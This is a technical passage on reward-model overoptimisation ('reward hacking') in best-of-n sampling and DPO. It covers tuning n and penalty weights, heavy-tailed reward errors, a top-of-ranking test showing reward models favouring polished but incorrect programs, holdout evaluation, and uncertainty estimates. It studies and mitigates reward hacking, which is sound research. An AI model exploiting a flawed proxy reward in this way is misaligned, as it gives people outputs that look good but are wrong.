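The exploit scores highest if $\lambda$ is below about 0.57, and the ordinary response scores highest if $\lambda$ is above 2. Coste and colleagues' best value, 0.5, would be too low here. The right range also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the suitable $\lambda$ halves.

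*From Curiosity to Caution* shows how much the weight on the penalty for unfamiliar responses can matter. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates for different weights, from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone).

| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

A developer who chose 0.2 would get only 1.3 of the 9.8 percentage points available. Too much caution does little harm on this task, because the policy's typical answers are usually correct. On tasks where typical answers are mediocre, too much caution could remove most of the benefit of sampling. The extreme case of caution is $n = 1$ in best-of-n, and in DPO it is a $\beta$ so large that the policy barely differs from the reference.

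### Finding the turning point from trusted scores

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, which sets $n$ from responses that have both a reward-model score and a trusted score:

1. Convert each reward-model score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 among the policy's responses.
2. Use the trusted scores to estimate $Q(u)$, the average true reward at each percentile.
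3. Find the $n$ at which further candidates stop raising the expected true reward, and round it to a whole number.

Best-of-n returns a response at percentile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected true reward is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives the condition for the turning point:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

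The factor $1 + n\log u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. For $n = 10$, this is about the 90th percentile. A slight increase in $n$ therefore makes responses below that percentile less likely and those above it more likely. At the turning point, the gain from one group exactly offsets the loss from the other.

For example, let $Q(u) = u - \tfrac12 u^{20}$. Quality then rises with the reward model's score up to the 89th percentile and falls after that. The integral gives

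$$V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{2(n+20)}$$

The condition holds at $n \approx 7.8$, so HedgeTune would choose 8 candidates. The expected reward is 0.48 for one candidate, 0.75 for eight and 0.60 for 64.

Soft best-of-n has a simpler condition. Its temperature is right when the true reward and the percentile have zero covariance among the responses it returns, because putting slightly more weight on high-scoring responses would then no longer raise the average true reward.

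$V(n)$ can turn more than once even when the true reward is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. For example, suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n then has an expected reward of 0.61 at $n = 3$, 0.05 at $n = 45$ and 0.99 at $n = 5{,}000$. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the more careful claim that $V(n)$ cannot turn more often than $Q(u)$ does. Solving for a single turning point could return the worst $n$ instead of the best, so it is safer to compute $V(n)$ over the whole range.

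Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with Coste and colleagues' design, using 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When the gold reward rose and then fell, the method found the peak. When a reward model disagreed with the gold reward throughout, soft best-of-n did best if it ignored the model's scores and picked responses at random. In a separate simulation, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for only the top 5% of responses. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature then achieved about 10% more true reward than standard best-of-n. Every response in these tests had a gold score, so the results do not show how many trusted scores the method needs.

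### Why the upper tail matters more than average accuracy

With 64 candidates, the selected response comes from the top 1% of the reward model's scores about half the time. A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is an average over the whole range of scores, so it can be high even when the model makes serious errors at the top.

Two hypothetical reward models judge a set of answers, half of which are correct. Both score correct answers one point higher on average and rank a correct answer above an incorrect one 71% of the time. The first model's errors follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails. The second's follow Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which very large errors are much more common. The table shows approximately how often best-of-n returns a correct answer.

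| Candidates | Thin-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 11 | 78% | 73% |
| 100 | 89% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 54% |

The two models are equally good for choosing between two answers, but with 10,000 candidates the second is hardly better than a random choice. Suppose an answer scores 10. The error is 9 if the answer is correct and 10 if it is incorrect. In the first model, where errors have thin tails, an error of 9 is about 400 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly correct. In the second, where errors have heavy tails, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the high score is weak evidence of quality.

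Gui and colleagues prove the general pattern for rewards within a fixed range and errors that do not depend on quality. As $n$ grows, best-of-n keeps improving if the errors are normal, levels off if their tails fall off exponentially, and eventually returns to the policy's average quality if the tails are heavier. They calculate that the best $n$ in this example is 11 for three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 for five. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random choice if the errors vary more for bad responses than for good ones.

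Tails also help explain when an ensemble's minimum works better than its mean. In the heavy-tailed example, one reward model overrates about 1 in 1,000 responses by more than 10 points. With five models whose errors are independent, the mean overrates about 1 in 22,000 by that much, usually because one model makes a very large error. The minimum practically never does, since all five models would have to overrate the same response by more than 10 points. This advantage again depends on having many candidates and on the models not sharing errors.

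### Testing the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues turn this into a test of whether a reward model is safe for best-of-n on a particular task, and up to what $n$. They use a public dataset with about 500 prompts per task and 32 responses to each prompt, with every response labelled correct or incorrect.

They split the prompts into two halves. On one half, they rank each prompt's responses by reward score and subtract the average correctness of all 32 from that of the top four. If the average difference over prompts is zero or positive, they keep $n = 32$. If it is negative, the highest-scoring responses are correct less often than randomly chosen ones, and they choose the $n$ with the highest accuracy on that half. They then measure the effect on the other half, swap the halves and repeat.

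The researchers applied the test to 13 reward models on five tasks. Only six of the 65 combinations had a negative difference, all of them in Python programming.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best $n$ | Accuracy lost by $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
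| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

For the last four, any selection made the programs worse. These models also rank programs worse than chance, which is expected because best-of-2 depends on a single comparison. Large size did not prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters. The overrated programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often included documentation, but less often contained examples or tests.

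Limiting $n$ raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on these six combinations and by 0.9 points over all 65. Soft best-of-$n$, with its temperature tuned on the same data, did about as well on the six. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the new test at predicting where a limit would help. The spread of the top scores, which requires no correctness labels, was no use for this. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the models.

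The result applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, the four that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average. A developer who changes the policy should therefore repeat the test.

A sample of 32 responses also can't show that a larger $n$ is safe, because it will rarely include an error that occurs once in 10,000. In a second experiment with 256 answers per problem, four reward models given both the question and the answer showed no statistically clear decline on two mathematics benchmarks. Serious overoptimisation may therefore be uncommon at moderate $n$ with recent reward models, at least on problems with checkable answers.

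### Separating selection from evaluation

A trusted score can be noisy too, for example when a language model judge gives the same answer a different score each time. Shah and Li propose holdout best-of-n, which reserves some of the scores for measuring the winner's quality, to keep the winner's curse out of the evaluation.

Suppose a judge scores two responses three times each.

| | First score | Second score | Third score | Mean |
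|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Response B | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 |

If we use all three scores both to choose and to evaluate, A wins with 6.0. Holdout best-of-n instead chooses by two scores and evaluates the winner by the remaining one. The first two scores favour B, whose third score is 3. The second and third favour A, whose first score is 7. The first and third also favour A, whose second score is 5. The estimate is the average of 3, 7 and 5, or 5.0.

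If the scores are independent and the judge does not change over time, this estimate is unbiased for a selector that uses two scores per response. Shah and Li prove that the three-score selector has no unbiased estimate if there are only three scores per response. Scoring the chosen response once more makes one possible, which takes 49 calls to the judge instead of 48 when there are 16 candidates.

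Removing the bias can make the estimate noisier. In a simulation with eight equally good candidates and 16 scores each, the mean squared error was 0.18 with holdout and 0.15 when the same scores served both purposes. Holdout is therefore most useful when systematic overstatement would be worse than random error.

Holdout doesn't remove errors that recur in every score. In another simulation, where two scores of the same response had a correlation of 0.4, holdout overstated the result by about a third of the scores' standard deviation. It wouldn't help at all with a reward model that always returns the same score for a response. Even with independent scores, holdout estimates the judge's average score, which can differ from what people want. All of Shah and Li's experiments use synthetic scores.

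Choosing $\lambda$, $n$ or $\beta$ requires the same care. The best of twenty settings tested on a small sample probably looks better than it is, so a developer should measure its performance on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Comparing uncertainty estimates

A well-chosen penalty weight is of little use if the uncertainty estimate is poor. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

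- an ensemble of small output networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which adjust all the model's layers;
- a DPO policy's implicit reward, recalculated with random parts of the network's final features switched off;
- a Bayesian output layer, which treats a response as uncertain if its features are rare in the training comparisons.

Each method gives a reward and a range around it, from which the researchers calculate a preference probability with upper and lower bounds. To measure calibration, they group comparisons by predicted probability and check how often people preferred the response. Predictions of 70% are well calibrated if people prefer those responses 70% of the time. When assessing the bounds, the researchers count an error only if the actual share falls outside them. Very wide bounds would therefore appear perfectly calibrated, so the researchers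 also give credit for confidence.

They call a prediction confident if the two responses' reward ranges do not overlap. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $c$ the share it ranks correctly and confidently, and $f$ the share it ranks wrongly but confidently. The ranking score is

$$\frac{c}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

Suppose two models both rank 80% of pairs correctly. The first is confident and right on 50% of all pairs, and confident and wrong on 5%, which gives a score of 0.46. The second is confident and right on 60%, and confident and wrong on 10%, which gives a score of 0.44. The second model scores lower because its additional confident mistakes outweigh its additional confident correct rankings.

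The researchers trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from versions that another team had trained as reward models on 26 million pairs. The size and earlier training of the starting model mattered most. The Bayesian layer had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of output networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods depend on the frozen model's features and did worse than the other two methods when they started from a general language model.

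For a developer, this suggests starting with a good reward model before trying more elaborate uncertainty estimates. But *RewardUQ* does not use the estimates to select responses or train a policy. An estimate that is well calibrated on ordinary pairs could still fail on the highest-scoring of several hundred responses.

### What caution costs

Best-of-n with an ensemble of $k$ reward models needs $k \times n$ scoring passes for every prompt. With five models and 64 candidates, that is 320 passes, in addition to generating the 64 responses. For DPO, the ensemble scores a fixed dataset once. Labelling 60,000 pairs with five models takes 600,000 passes, as many as best-of-64 needs for 1,875 prompts. If the developer picks each pair from 16 samples, the labelling takes 4.8 million passes, as many as best-of-64 needs for 15,000 prompts. DPO also requires training the policy, but after that each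 answer needs only one generation and no reward model.

An ensemble whose members share one network needs much less computing than five separate models, which narrows the gap in computing between ensembles and caution. Caution needs two passes besides the reward model's own, and all three can run in parallel. Coste and colleagues used 700 A100 GPU hours to trace a whole curve, so that figure doesn't estimate how much computing either method normally needs.

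Best-of-n is easier to tune than DPO. A developer can use one set of trusted labels for a pool of responses to test every $n$ up to the size of the pool and every $\lambda$. One half of Gui and colleagues' data for a task contains about 8,000 labelled responses. Labelling that many is practical when a program can check the answers, but expensive when people must judge them. DPO needs a new training run for each $\beta$, and each resulting policy writes new responses that someone has to judge. Testing seven values of $\beta$ at five checkpoints on 500 prompts would take 17,500 judgments. If the chosen setting later proves wrong, a developer can change $n$ or $\lambda$ without retraining, but would have to retrain a DPO policy.
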